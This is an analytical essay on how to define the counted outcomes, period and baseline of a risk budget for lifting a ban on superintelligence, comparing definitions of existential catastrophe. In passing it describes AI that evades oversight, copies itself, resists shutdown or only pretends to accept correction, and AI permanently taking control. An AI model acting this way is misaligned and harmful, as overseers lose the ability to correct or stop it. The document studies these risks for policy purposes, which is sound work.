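# Which bad outcomes should count against a risk budget for superintelligence

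## What a risk budget for superintelligence is

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of mental work. Nobody has built it. *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's case against building superintelligence with present methods, includes economic, scientific and military ability in its definition. The nonprofit's researchers expect AI to advance quickly from human level to superintelligence. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad routes to disaster that experts fear. People might turn very powerful AI into a weapon, or they might lose control of a system that evades oversight, copies itself and resists shutdown.

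Even if developers and governments take precautions against both, some probability of disaster will remain. Residual risk is the probability of a bad outcome that remains after all safeguards are in place. The European Union's AI Act requires the residual risk from each hazard of a high-risk system, and the system's overall residual risk, to be "judged to be acceptable" (quoted in Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*), but the clause doesn't set a numerical limit.

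A risk budget for superintelligence is a list of outcomes and the largest residual risk of those outcomes at which a government or treaty would permit superintelligence. The outcomes on the list are called the counted outcomes, and the largest permitted risk, such as 1%, is called the threshold.

### Bans that lift on a condition

Risk budgets matter most for conditional bans, which forbid an activity until some stated condition holds. The best-known example is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, organized by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Its signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement, printed in full in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for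 a prohibition*, asks for a prohibition that would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it.

Neither condition mentions a probability, and what they require depends heavily on the meaning of "safely". The institute's accompanying list of concerns ranges from economic displacement and lost civil liberties to national security risks and human extinction. Two people could sign the same statement while one takes "safely" to mean that nobody dies and the other takes it to mean that nobody loses their freedom.

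A month later, a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training any AI model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24, track AI chips, and restrict research that leads toward superintelligence. The treaty's numerical limits apply to computing power, which inspectors can measure, rather than to risk.

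The draft is much looser about when the ban should end. The conditions "may include" a field of alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) with a years-long record of success, a settled consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to build the technology with due caution. World leaders "may also wish" to require progress on unemployment, power concentration and geopolitical instability. The treaty would last indefinitely, and changing it would require consensus on an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. To end the ban, these two governments would therefore have to agree that the danger had passed, even though they would have no agreed way to measure it.

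### Outcome, period and baseline

Suppose the two governments agreed that the risk must be below 1%. They would still need to specify which outcomes count, over what period, and against what baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) places such choices in the planning stage of risk management, before anyone analyzes the risk, because planning settles which kinds of impact get attention and how much risk is acceptable.

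Koessler and colleagues say that a regulator setting a risk threshold has to decide which type of risk it covers before deciding its level. In civil aviation, for example, the permitted rate of failure depends on how severe the failure is. The American guidance tabulated in *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a survey of safety standards on the forum LessWrong, allows a minor failure at most about once in a thousand flight-hours, but requires a catastrophic one to be rarer than once in a billion.

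The choice of which outcomes to count can also decide whether a risk budget permits superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models how rival states might decide to pause development, gives median forecasts of human extinction near 5%. It uses 15% for catastrophic outcomes in general, which include permanent loss of human control and lasting damage to global institutions. With a threshold of 10%, the technology would be permitted if the budget counted only extinction, but forbidden if it counted the wider class. The 15% is rough, since it rests partly on surveys that asked about outcomes as loosely defined as "bad or extremely bad", but counting more outcomes makes a brea­ch of the budget more likely whatever the exact figure.

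A risk budget also has to specify a period. Aviation regulators state their limit per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A 1% risk that humanity runs once is very different from a 1% risk every year, which would add up to about 63% over a century. Much of the danger from superintelligence might fall in the first few years after someone builds it, so a limit on the average yearly risk over a century could allow a very dangerous first decade.

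The baseline is what would probably happen if nobody built superintelligence, including any catastrophes that could still happen. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of extinction this century is 0.5% without superintelligence and 1.3% with it. The project would exceed a 1% limit on total risk but meet a 1% limit on added risk, because it adds only 0.8 percentage points. Regulators in other fields use baselines. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk* also lists the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal that a plant should add less than 0.1% to the background risk of early death or cancer.

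People disagree about what the baseline implies for AI. A contributor to *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a discussion on the same forum, argues that we should ask which AI policy would most reduce existential risks of every kind. Someone who thought AI fairly safe and other threats serious might then favor doing nothing, or even speeding AI up. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk* argues instead that there is no looming threat against which superintelligence is the only hope, so tolerance for risk should be very low. This dispute is about facts as much as values, and drafters can't avoid it by leaving out the baseline.

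Company practice offers little help in defining a risk budget. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy 3% for defining its risk tolerance. The policy rules out certain risks of "severe harm" without defining the phrase, and has no acceptance criteria for misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. The paper recommends stating a maximum for each domain of risk, ideally in terms of both probability and severity.

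### The five candidate outcomes

Human extinction is the death of every human being. People who propose thresholds name this outcome most often, and it is the standard of comparison for the other four.

Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but lose for good any real say over their collective future, even if their lives are very comfortable. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, distinguishes it from mass death in a remark quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. He expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, and says most people "could die" in that case.

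Value lock-in happens when one set of values or institutions becomes fixed for a very long time and nobody can correct it. The people who lock in the values may not see them as bad.

Extreme power concentration means that one person or a small group gains control over everyone else, and nobody can challenge it. Scher and colleagues think that, on the current path, perhaps one to ten people would control superintelligence, and they warn of "permanent authoritarian lock-in". Concentrated power can lead to value lock-in, but either can happen without the other, since a dictatorship can collapse and a large majority can lock in its values without a dictator.

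Astronomical suffering is suffering on a scale far beyond all that has existed on Earth. Writers often call the risk of such suffering "s-risk". The victims could be humans, animals or, if they can suffer, artificial minds.

Many writers use a broader term, existential catastrophe, for human extinction or any other event that permanently destroys most of the potential value of humanity's future. Whether disempowerment, concentrated power and astronomical suffering also qualify depends on what makes a future valuable, and drafters have treated them differently. Scher and colleagues include extinction, disempowerment and concentrated power in their overview of AI risks but leave out astronomical suffering.

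### Thresholds that people have proposed

Few public figures have said how much risk they would accept. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, gave the most specific answer in pre-trial testimony on 2 December 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In the passage printed in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell says that the risk of extinction should be similar to or lower than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards, and that humanity would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million per year. He was asked about artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans in every area, which most forecasters expect before superintelligence.

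Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, has said that even a 1% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that the same is true of "less radical events" such as "destroying our democracies" (Fortune, 2025). Scher and colleagues reject a 10% risk of extinction in one passage and a 10% risk of "catastrophic outcomes" in another.

| Proposal | Threshold | Outcome named | Period | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
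| Russell, in PC Gamer | About 1 in 100 million | Extinction | Per year | Background risk from asteroids and similar hazards |
| Bengio, in Fortune | Below 1% | Extinction; also lesser catastrophes such as the destruction of democracies | None | None |
| Scher and colleagues, main argument | Below 10% | Extinction | None | None |
| Scher and colleagues, conclusion | Below 10% | "Catastrophic outcomes" | None | None |
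| Statement signatories, in Future of Life Institute | No number | None; the test is "safely and controllably" | None | None |

Only Russell's proposal has an entry in every column. Bengio and Scher and colleagues name a level of risk that is too high but don't say how far below it a project would have to be. Russell's yearly figure adds up to about one in a million over a century, which is 10,000 times lower than 1%. He has also told the broadcaster NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence", but he has given a number only for extinction.

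Estimates, which forecast how likely a disaster is, are far more common than thresholds, and the two are easy to confuse. Researchers call their estimates p(doom), and Axios notes that some of them mean extinction by "doom" while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control. A few people name a specific outcome. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment research team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could mean any of the five outcomes or none of them.

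Hinton has given both specific and vague estimates of the risk from AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute quotes him giving a 10% chance that AI will "wipe out humanity in the next 20 years", and elsewhere a figure above 50% for "the existential threat", with no period. Survey questions can be vague too. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Extinction was only an example, so respondents had to decide for themselves what else qualified. A regulator cannot check any of these vaguer estimates against a threshold for extinction, because nobody knows how much of the probability is for extinction.

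### Three moral views

Deciding which outcomes should count against the budget is partly a moral question. Koessler and colleagues observe that any criterion for accepting risk may reflect an ethical view, and that people who use these criteria rarely say which one. Three ethical views matter most for choosing the outcomes.

On the total view, a future is better the more well-being it contains, including that of people who do not yet exist. Extinction is then terrible mainly because later generations who could have lived good lives will never exist.

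On the person-affecting view, an outcome matters only through its effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we decide. Extinction would still kill about eight billion people, so a 1% chance of it amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The generations that would never exist add nothing to the loss, because never existing is not a loss for anyone. The view also discounts much of the far future if humanity survives, because a change as large as superintelligence would affect who has children with whom, and so which people are born.

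People with suffering-focused views give preventing severe suffering priority over creating happiness, though they differ on how much. They have reason to rank astronomical suffering as much worse than extinction, because an empty future contains no suffering.

The first two views can judge the same scenario differently. Suppose AI permanently takes all important decisions away from humans and makes everyone alive richer and healthier. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, says that many longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, regard this as an existential catastrophe. They see it as a drastic and permanent loss of what humanity could have become. Someone with a person-affecting view could see mostly benefits, unless having a say in the future is itself part of a good life.

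### The order of the task

The drafter of a risk budget first chooses a rule for what counts, such as "count every existential catastrophe". The philosopher Hilary Greaves has defined "existential catastrophe" in several ways. The drafter then tests each of the five outcomes against the rule. Extinction comes first because it is the simplest case and the one where Nick Bostrom's 2026 model of when to build superintelligence is most useful.

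Next comes addition. Each new counted outcome uses up part of the threshold, though an event that fits two descriptions, such as a dictatorship that also locks in its values, should be charged only once. If the outcomes are not equally bad, the drafter can give each a badness weight, which expresses how bad it is as a multiple of the badness of extinction. Extinction itself has weight 1. With p for the probability of an outcome and w for its weight, the condition for lifting the ban becomes:

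w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₅p₅ ≤ threshold

The left-hand side is the weighted total. In another invented example, extinction has a probability of 0.4%, disempowerment has a probability of 1%, and nothing else is counted. The unweighted sum is 1.4%, which exceeds a 1% threshold. If disempowerment is half as bad as extinction, the weighted total is 0.9% and the project passes.

The last decision is whether to set one limit on total risk or a separate limit for each outcome. Aviation regulators set separate limits by severity, and the EU's clause on residual risk requires the risk to be acceptable both for each hazard and overall.

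## Choosing a rule for what counts

In September 2026 three AI researchers warned publicly about the technology they had helped to build at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, wrote that it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and Evan Hubinger agreed that AI "could kill all humans". Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on supervising very capable AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed the three statements together, although Marks had named a class of outcomes and the other two had named only extinction. Marks ended his post with the hope of preventing "extinction-level bad outcomes" and gave no example other than extinction.

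Within two days, Sebastian Benthall (2026) objected in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* that nobody had explained what "similarly bad outcomes" meant. He used a standard formula from risk analysis to show why this matters. Risk is the probability of a hazard multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable the exposed thing is. With extinction, the exposed thing is every human life from that date on. Geoffrey Hinton had just told the BBC that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the most intelligent species should ask a chicken. Benthall replied that domination by AI is "a different Exposure". People could all survive it, but they would lose control.

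Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) mixed extinction with permanent loss of control. It included Paul Christiano among the pioneers, although the risk he described was a permanent loss of control. The wording of a question can also change the estimates. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers described by Fortune (2026), the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question specifically mentioned humanity losing control of advanced AI.

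If a treaty copied Marks's phrase, whoever estimated the risk would also decide what the treaty covered. Drafters can avoid this by agreeing on a general rule before they discuss specific outcomes. Otherwise each government is likely to argue for counting the outcomes it already fears and find reasons afterwards.

### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

The most cited rule comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). It defines an existential risk as a danger that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early, or will lose most of its potential for "desirable future development" and never get it back.

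Bostrom measures a catastrophe by the future it destroys. If Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, extinction would prevent at least 10^16 lives of normal length. He quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the 99% war could still have a long history ahead of them.

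By the same reasoning, people could survive and still lose nearly everything that Bostrom cares about. He therefore adds three classes of catastrophe to extinction, all defined in terms of "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest possible. In permanent stagnation, humanity never reaches maturity. In a flawed realization, humanity reaches it but can only ever achieve a small part of the value it could have had. One example is a rich civilization of machines that lack consciousness, so nobody is there to enjoy the wealth. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently.

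Bostrom's examples of stagnation include a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. A permanent ban on superintelligence might qualify as stagnation under this definition, so the same rule could be used to argue both for the ban and against it.

In the forum post *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, the pseudonymous Arepo (2022) argues that definitions of this kind include too much. Under these definitions, it would be an existential catastrophe if civilization lived happily on Earth until the Sun died but never spread to other stars, even though nobody alive would recognize it as one. Humanity could even cause this outcome by adopting a moral view on which larger populations are not better. Arepo accepts the total view but still thinks the terminology shouldn't presuppose it.

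Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, uses a shorter definition of existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He doesn't mention extinction separately because it destroys that potential anyway. Ord divides existential catastrophes into a world without humans, a world without civilization, and an "unrecoverable dystopia" where civilization survives in a terrible form "with little or no value". His description of dystopia seems narrower than his definition. A society could lose most of its long-term potential and still be comfortable, and few people would say that such a society had little or no value.

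### Greaves's candidate definitions

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) systematically compares the available definitions, beginning with the extinction of the human species. This is a poor rule even for extinction. Humanity must die out eventually, if only when the universe can no longer support life, so the rule has to specify premature extinction. The word "species" is also a problem, because if our descendants changed so much that biologists would classify them as a new species, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct even though nothing bad need have happened.

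Greaves's improved version is the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. If conscious machines with good lives replaced us, this would not count, even if the machines had killed every human being. Greaves judges from an impartial point of view, on which it doesn't matter who has the good lives. Many governments that might sign a treaty would surely want the deaths of all their citizens to count, so they should write "human beings" instead and make an exception for voluntary change.

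Either version also leaves out cases that worry researchers as much as extinction does. Greaves mentions a nuclear war after which advanced civilization never returns, and a totalitarian regime that permanently controls the world and keeps most people in misery. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a regime that prevents all rebellion for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone. A rule limited to extinction would count the eruption but not the regime's takeover, when most of the damage happened.

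Greaves next considers the loss of a large fraction of the actual value of humanity's future. This rule covers the permanent dictatorship, but nobody could be certain that such a loss had happened. A regime that looked permanent might fall after ten years, and then its rise would not have been an existential catastrophe. The rule also includes too much. If you helped a stranger across the road, and by a long chain of accidents this changed who was born and led to a dictatorship a century later, your help would count as an existential catastrophe.

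Her third candidate replaces actual value with expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Write E for the expected value of the future now, E(C) for its expected value if some event C happens, and E(X) for its expected value if humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X))

where α is the "large fraction". Greaves suggests 90% for α but says that 50% would also be reasonable.

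In her example, a dictatorship has a 1% chance of being overthrown. With invented numbers, the future might now be worth 100, extinction 0 and life under the regime 5. If a successful revolt would restore the full 100, the expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 6. The loss is about 94, so the takeover counts whether α is 50% or 90%. If the chance of a successful revolt were 20%, the expected value would be 24 and the loss 76, so the takeover would count with α at 50% but not at 90%.

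An expected-value rule has to distinguish events that cause a loss from events that only reveal one. Greaves imagines a dictatorship whose subjects hope to overthrow it, while only its inner circle knows that AI has made it permanent. If the subjects discovered the truth, their estimate of the future's value would fall sharply, so a rule that counted any such fall would treat the discovery as a catastrophe. Greaves avoids this by considering only what an event would cause, and the discovery doesn't make the dictatorship permanent.

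Counting almost the same disaster twice could distort a risk budget. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also prefer an expected-value definition, and they accept that humanity could suffer two existential catastrophes in a row, first when a regime takes over and again when the last hope of escape disappears. If a takeover has a 2% probability, and 99% of such regimes later become inescapable, adding the probabilities of the two events gives 3.98%.

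The last candidate is loss of potential, the wording Bostrom and Ord use. Greaves thinks it is either mistaken or another name for expected value. If "potential" means the best future still possible, the dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape has destroyed none of it, because humanity could still escape and reach that future. Even extinction might not count, since physics allows a minuscule chance that random fluctuations would restore humanity. "Potential" could also mean the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. But this reading would ignore many of the feared scenarios, such as lasting dictatorships, which are catastrophes because people would not act well.

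Greaves prefers a rule that counts the permanent loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value. She suggests the word "permanent" because of an unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people. They all die before 2200, and life then returns to normal. The loss of value could be as large as in extinction, but she would rather keep attention on the lasting losses that people fear. A drafter who wants the budget to count brief but enormous suffering would have to leave out "permanent".

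### When extinction is a poor benchmark

All the value-based definitions use extinction to show how bad an outcome has to be. Greaves points out that this works only for people who think extinction would be enormously bad. Some person-affecting and suffering-focused views may not imply this. Some philosophers also argue that humans do so much harm to other animals that our early extinction would be an improvement.

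Her formula counts too many events as existential catastrophes for people who don't think extinction would be bad. If someone thinks extinction would be neither good nor bad, E − E(X) is zero, and any event that makes the future even slightly worse counts. If they think extinction would be good, the right-hand side is negative, and even an event that changes nothing counts. But people with these views can still be horrified by a permanent global dictatorship, and they need a way to express that.

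Two governments could both accept Marks's phrase "similarly bad" and still disagree about whether it covers a war that killed 99% of humanity. On a person-affecting view, the war would be almost as bad as one that killed everyone, so it would clearly qualify. On the total view, it might be far less bad if the survivors rebuilt civilization. A treaty can avoid this problem by describing the required loss directly, for instance as the deaths of most people alive, instead of comparing it with extinction.

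### How much loss is enough

Even people who agree on the benchmark have to decide how much of the future's value must disappear before an outcome counts. William MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, offer a simple model that shows how difficult this is. They set the value of extinction at 0% and the value of the best feasible future at 100%. "Best feasible" means a future at the 99.99th percentile, so that only one chance in ten thousand remains of something better. The expected value of the future is then roughly

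S × F

where S is the probability of surviving this century and F is the average value of the future if we do. "Surviving" has a special meaning here. Humanity fails to survive if something practically guarantees a future of near-zero value, which the model defines as within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A worthless future under AI control would be a failure to survive even if humans were still alive.

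For illustration, MacAskill and Trammell set S, the chance that humanity survives, at 80% and F, the average value of the future if it does, at 10%. The expected value is then 8 points out of 100, an expected loss of 92. The 20% of cases in which humanity doesn't survive account for 20 of the lost points. The other 80% account for 72, because the future in those cases falls 90 points short on average. A risk budget that counted only near-zero futures would therefore leave out 78% of the expected loss. Raising the average value of a surviving future from 10 to 12.5 points would do as much good as eliminating the risk of not surviving.

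A loose cutoff has the opposite fault. Suppose the budget counts as a failure every future worth less than half of the best feasible one. If surviving futures are worth 10% of the best on average, and none is worse than extinction, at most a fifth of them can be worth 50% or more. At least 84% of all futures would be failures, so superintelligence could never meet a 50% threshold, let alone a 1% one. Humanity would probably fail the same test without superintelligence.

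The table repeats both calculations for the other values of S and F that MacAskill and Trammell consider reasonable.

| Chance of surviving (S) | Average value if we survive (F) | Share of lost value left out by the strict cutoff | Smallest share of futures that fail the loose cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 48% | 35% |
| 80% | 10% | 78% | 84% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% | 90% |
| 99% | 1% | 99% | 98% |

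These numbers are guesses made with little evidence, and F in particular depends on how good one thinks the best future could be. But even in the row with the most optimistic value of F, the strict cutoff leaves out almost half of the loss.

A cutoff would do little harm if nearly all possible futures were either excellent or almost worthless, because it could go anywhere in the gap between them. Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful in that situation. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, rejects two arguments for expecting such a gap. One is that any decent civilization would eventually discover what is good and pursue it. The other is that there is a limit to how good a future can be, and most surviving civilizations would come close to it. The reply to the first argument seems especially strong. An immortal dictator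 could produce a future of almost any quality, depending on what the dictator wanted, and might learn what is good without caring about it.

The same paper shows how a cutoff can mislead a government that is choosing safeguards. Suppose a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but would make all later civilization 5% less valuable by entrenching authoritarian control. The expected loss of 5% outweighs the expected gain of about 1%. Yet under a budget that counts only existential catastrophes, the world government looks like a pure improvement, because a 5% loss is far too small to count. Developers of superintelligence could be similarly tempted to meet the threshold with oppressive safeguards.

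Drafters can reduce the problem by changing what they measure the loss against. MacAskill and Trammell use the best feasible future, while Greaves uses the future we can expect now. A future worth 5% of the best feasible one is a 95% loss against the first baseline. But if we now expect a future worth 8%, the loss against the second is 3 points out of 8, or 38%, which would not count even with α at 50%. Cotton-Barratt and Ord similarly object to Bostrom's definition that if we compare ourselves with the most optimistic future, missing a wonderful opportunity is itself a catastrophe.

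The drawback of Greaves's measure, though, is that it varies with the person who uses it. An optimist who expects a future worth 60% would see the same 5% future as a 92% loss from what they expected, and would count it. Greaves accepts that an event may be an existential catastrophe relative to one evaluator and not to another. This is tolerable in philosophy, but in a treaty it would mean that each party had its own list of which outcomes count.

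### Rules an inspector could apply

One response is to base the rule on observable facts rather than value judgments. Bostrom notes that extinction and permanent stagnation are already defined this way, whereas flawed realization and subsequent ruination require a judgment about what is good. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition of existential catastrophe might have advantages. Scientists could use it in settings that discourage moral language, and disagreements about values would affect it differently. Greaves isn't persuaded that anyone should look for such a definition, and observes that the only ones so far are limited to extinction.

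Her doubts are easier to understand with some examples. The rules below are invented, but they resemble clauses that a negotiator might propose.

| Descriptive rule | A case it wrongly leaves out | A case it wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of people die within ten years | A permanent dictatorship that kills few people | On the total view, a disaster followed by full recovery |
| No country holds national elections | A world in which elections continue but change nothing | A period of emergency rule that ends |
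| No human institution can overrule the AI systems in charge | A dictator who controls those systems | A narrow safety mechanism, such as one against nuclear launches, that people chose to put beyond anyone's control |

An inspector could apply the rule about deaths with little argument. Elections are almost as easy to observe, but a government could keep holding them after they stopped mattering. It is harder to establish whether anyone can overrule an AI, because the AI might allow minor corrections and resist only when something important was at stake. Adding a requirement of irreversibility would remove some wrongly included cases, such as temporary emergency rule, but would not help with the cases in the middle column.

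Greaves describes a compromise that suits a risk budget better than either extreme. Drafters can start with a value-based definition, decide which real cases it covers, and then replace the moral words with descriptions of those cases. The resulting definition is narrower and depends on the drafters' beliefs about which dangers are realistic, but later assessors don't have to share the drafters' philosophy. The drafters would do the moral reasoning once, openly, and each entry on the final list would describe something an outsider could check.

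### A four-part test

The difficulties with these definitions suggest four questions to ask before counting an outcome against the budget. Is it severe enough? Is it permanent? Would superintelligence be responsible for it? Could assessors recognize it?

A severity requirement needs to specify how much value must be lost and which future the loss is measured against. "A large loss of value" is too vague, because which outcomes qualify depends on α and on the future the drafters choose for comparison. They could require, for example, the loss of at least half the value that the future would be expected to have without superintelligence. Before negotiations end, they should translate this threshold into descriptions of outcomes, such as the deaths of most people or the end of any human say over government.

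Permanence is a matter of degree. Requiring that recovery be impossible would be a mistake, because it would exclude Greaves's dictatorship, which had a 1% chance of ending and clearly belongs on the list. Arepo argues that there is little reason to divide outcomes sharply into recoverable and unrecoverable at all, but a treaty has to draw the line somewhere. A threshold such as "less than a 5% chance of recovery within a thousand years" is arbitrary, as a speed limit is, but forecasters can at least discuss it.

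Benthall's other complaint matters for attribution. He writes that if an AI agent helped someone design a virus that killed everyone, the direct hazard would be the virus, and if an AI launched nuclear weapons, it would be the weapons. He wonders why people who fear these disasters don't worry more about epidemiology and disarmament. He adds that someone might have invented the same virus a little later without AI.

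This is a good argument for investing in public health, but it doesn't show that the deaths should be left out of the budget. The budget should count the risk that superintelligence adds to the baseline, whatever the weapon. Superintelligence adds little risk over a century if the virus would have appeared a year later anyway, but it adds the whole risk if nobody could otherwise have made the virus. Drafters should also limit attribution to causes that someone could reasonably foresee, to avoid the problem of the stranger crossing the road. Stagnation under a permanent ban fails this part of the test because superintelligence would not have caused it. It belongs in the baseline, as a possible harm from not building superintelligence.

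The last question is whether assessors could recognize the outcome, meaning whether someone with a complete description of the future could say that it counts. The people living through a catastrophe may not know about it, as in Greaves's secretly permanent dictatorship, but their ignorance is no reason to leave it out. Bostrom's civilization of unconscious machines is a hard case because two assessors could agree about every physical fact and still disagree about whether the machines had experiences. Scientists have no accepted test for that.

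If an entry fails this part of the test, drafters have reason to try rewriting it before they drop it. Bostrom argues that if we are unsure whether something would be bad, but sure that it would not be good, we have reason to avoid it. Drafters could therefore count "machines replace humans, and there is no scientific consensus that the machines are conscious". An inspector could apply that wording without solving the problem of consciousness.

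### Two assessors and one future

A practical way to find a bad rule is to give two honest assessors the same detailed description of a future and see if they disagree on whether it counts. In one such future, ten billion people live long, healthy lives on Earth. AI systems write the laws and allocate resources. People elect local councils, but no human can ever change the important decisions, and nobody will ever settle another planet.

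An assessor who follows Bostrom might count this future as a destruction of potential. One who uses Ord's description of dystopia would not, because ten billion good lives have much more than "little or no value". Suppose both assign a probability of 3% to this future and 0.4% to extinction. The first would report a total risk of 3.4% and the second 0.4%. Under a 1% threshold, their governments would reach opposite decisions about whether to build superintelligence.

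The assessors agree about every fact and every probability, so the fault is in the rule, and no further research on AI safety could resolve their disagreement. If one of them instead thought that the AI systems might later return power to humans, the description would be incomplete, and the drafters should add the missing fact and ask again. Negotiators could test a proposed rule on a dozen such futures before anyone signs, while it is still easy to change.

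Even when both assessors agree that a future counts, the rule is too broad if neither would give up anything to prevent it. One example would be the extinction of *Homo sapiens* through gradual and voluntary change, which counts under Greaves's simplest definition.

Greaves notes that people with different moral views may agree on which events are catastrophes but disagree about how bad they are, or agree about how bad a catastrophe is but disagree about which events qualify. She thinks neither arrangement is clearly better for discussion. For a treaty, a shared list seems much better, because assessors in every country can then estimate the probabilities of the same outcomes while their governments continue to argue about how much weight each one deserves.

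## Counting human extinction alone

The narrowest risk budget would count only human extinction. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Timothy Gowers (2026) uses "x-risk", which is normally short for existential risk, to mean only the risk that AI makes humanity extinct.

Gowers, a mathematician and Fields medallist, worried more about climate change than AI until recently. He began to study AI risk after Jacob Tsimerman, another medallist, left mathematical research for AI safety and asked him to advise a new institute. Gowers writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. Because his calculation needs only the size of the world's population, readers can accept it without agreeing on what makes a society free or how much future generations matter.

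### The case for a single entry

Extinction is much easier to define than the other outcomes a risk budget might count. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of possible causes, observes that "global catastrophic risks" lack a single crisp definition. A clear definition also lets researchers study extinction systematically. Gowers describes a paper by Tsimerman and Andrew Critch that sorts the ways AI might kill everyone into classes and gives example scenarios for each.

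Most moral views also condemn extinction, though for different reasons. Some suffering-focused views may not, but few governments would defend a policy by arguing that extinction might be an improvement.

A list containing only extinction is also hard to stretch for political ends. If a treaty counted "catastrophic political outcomes", American negotiators might include a world dominated by China, and Chinese negotiators might include one dominated by the United States. No project could then satisfy both. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that defining existential risk by lost value ties the field to one group's values, and they would study extinction and global catastrophes separately from the ethics of either. Their argument supports counting other measurable disasters as well as extinction.

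Governments could still exaggerate or play down the probability of extinction. But they would at least be arguing about evidence.

### Definitions from forecasting tournaments

Forecasters need precise definitions because someone has to score their predictions. The best-known example comes from the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained alive. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, one of the organizers explains that they asked separately about "catastrophic risk", the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years.

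According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's summary, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate short-term predictions, gave 9% and 1%. These figures cover all causes, including AI. Both groups assigned most of their probability of catastrophe to disasters that leave survivors, which an extinction-only budget does not count.

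The institute later used a broader definition in a study of disagreements about AI. According to Jhrosenberg on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main outcome was extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse meant at least a million years with a world population below one million or yearly world output below $1 trillion. This definition covers the permanent loss of civilization without requiring a judgment about values. Forecasters can reason about it, although nobody will be able to score their forecasts.

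Estimates of extinction risk are shaky even when extinction is clearly defined. In late 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 1% chance to *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) and 2% to the narrower question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024). These estimates are hard to reconcile unless forecasters think artificial general intelligence (AGI) may well not arrive this century, though rounding could explain part of the gap. A difference of one percentage point would hardly matter in most forecasts, but here it is as large as a 1% risk threshold. Forecasters also have a weak incentive to get extinction questions right, since nobody can collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction.

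### Hard cases

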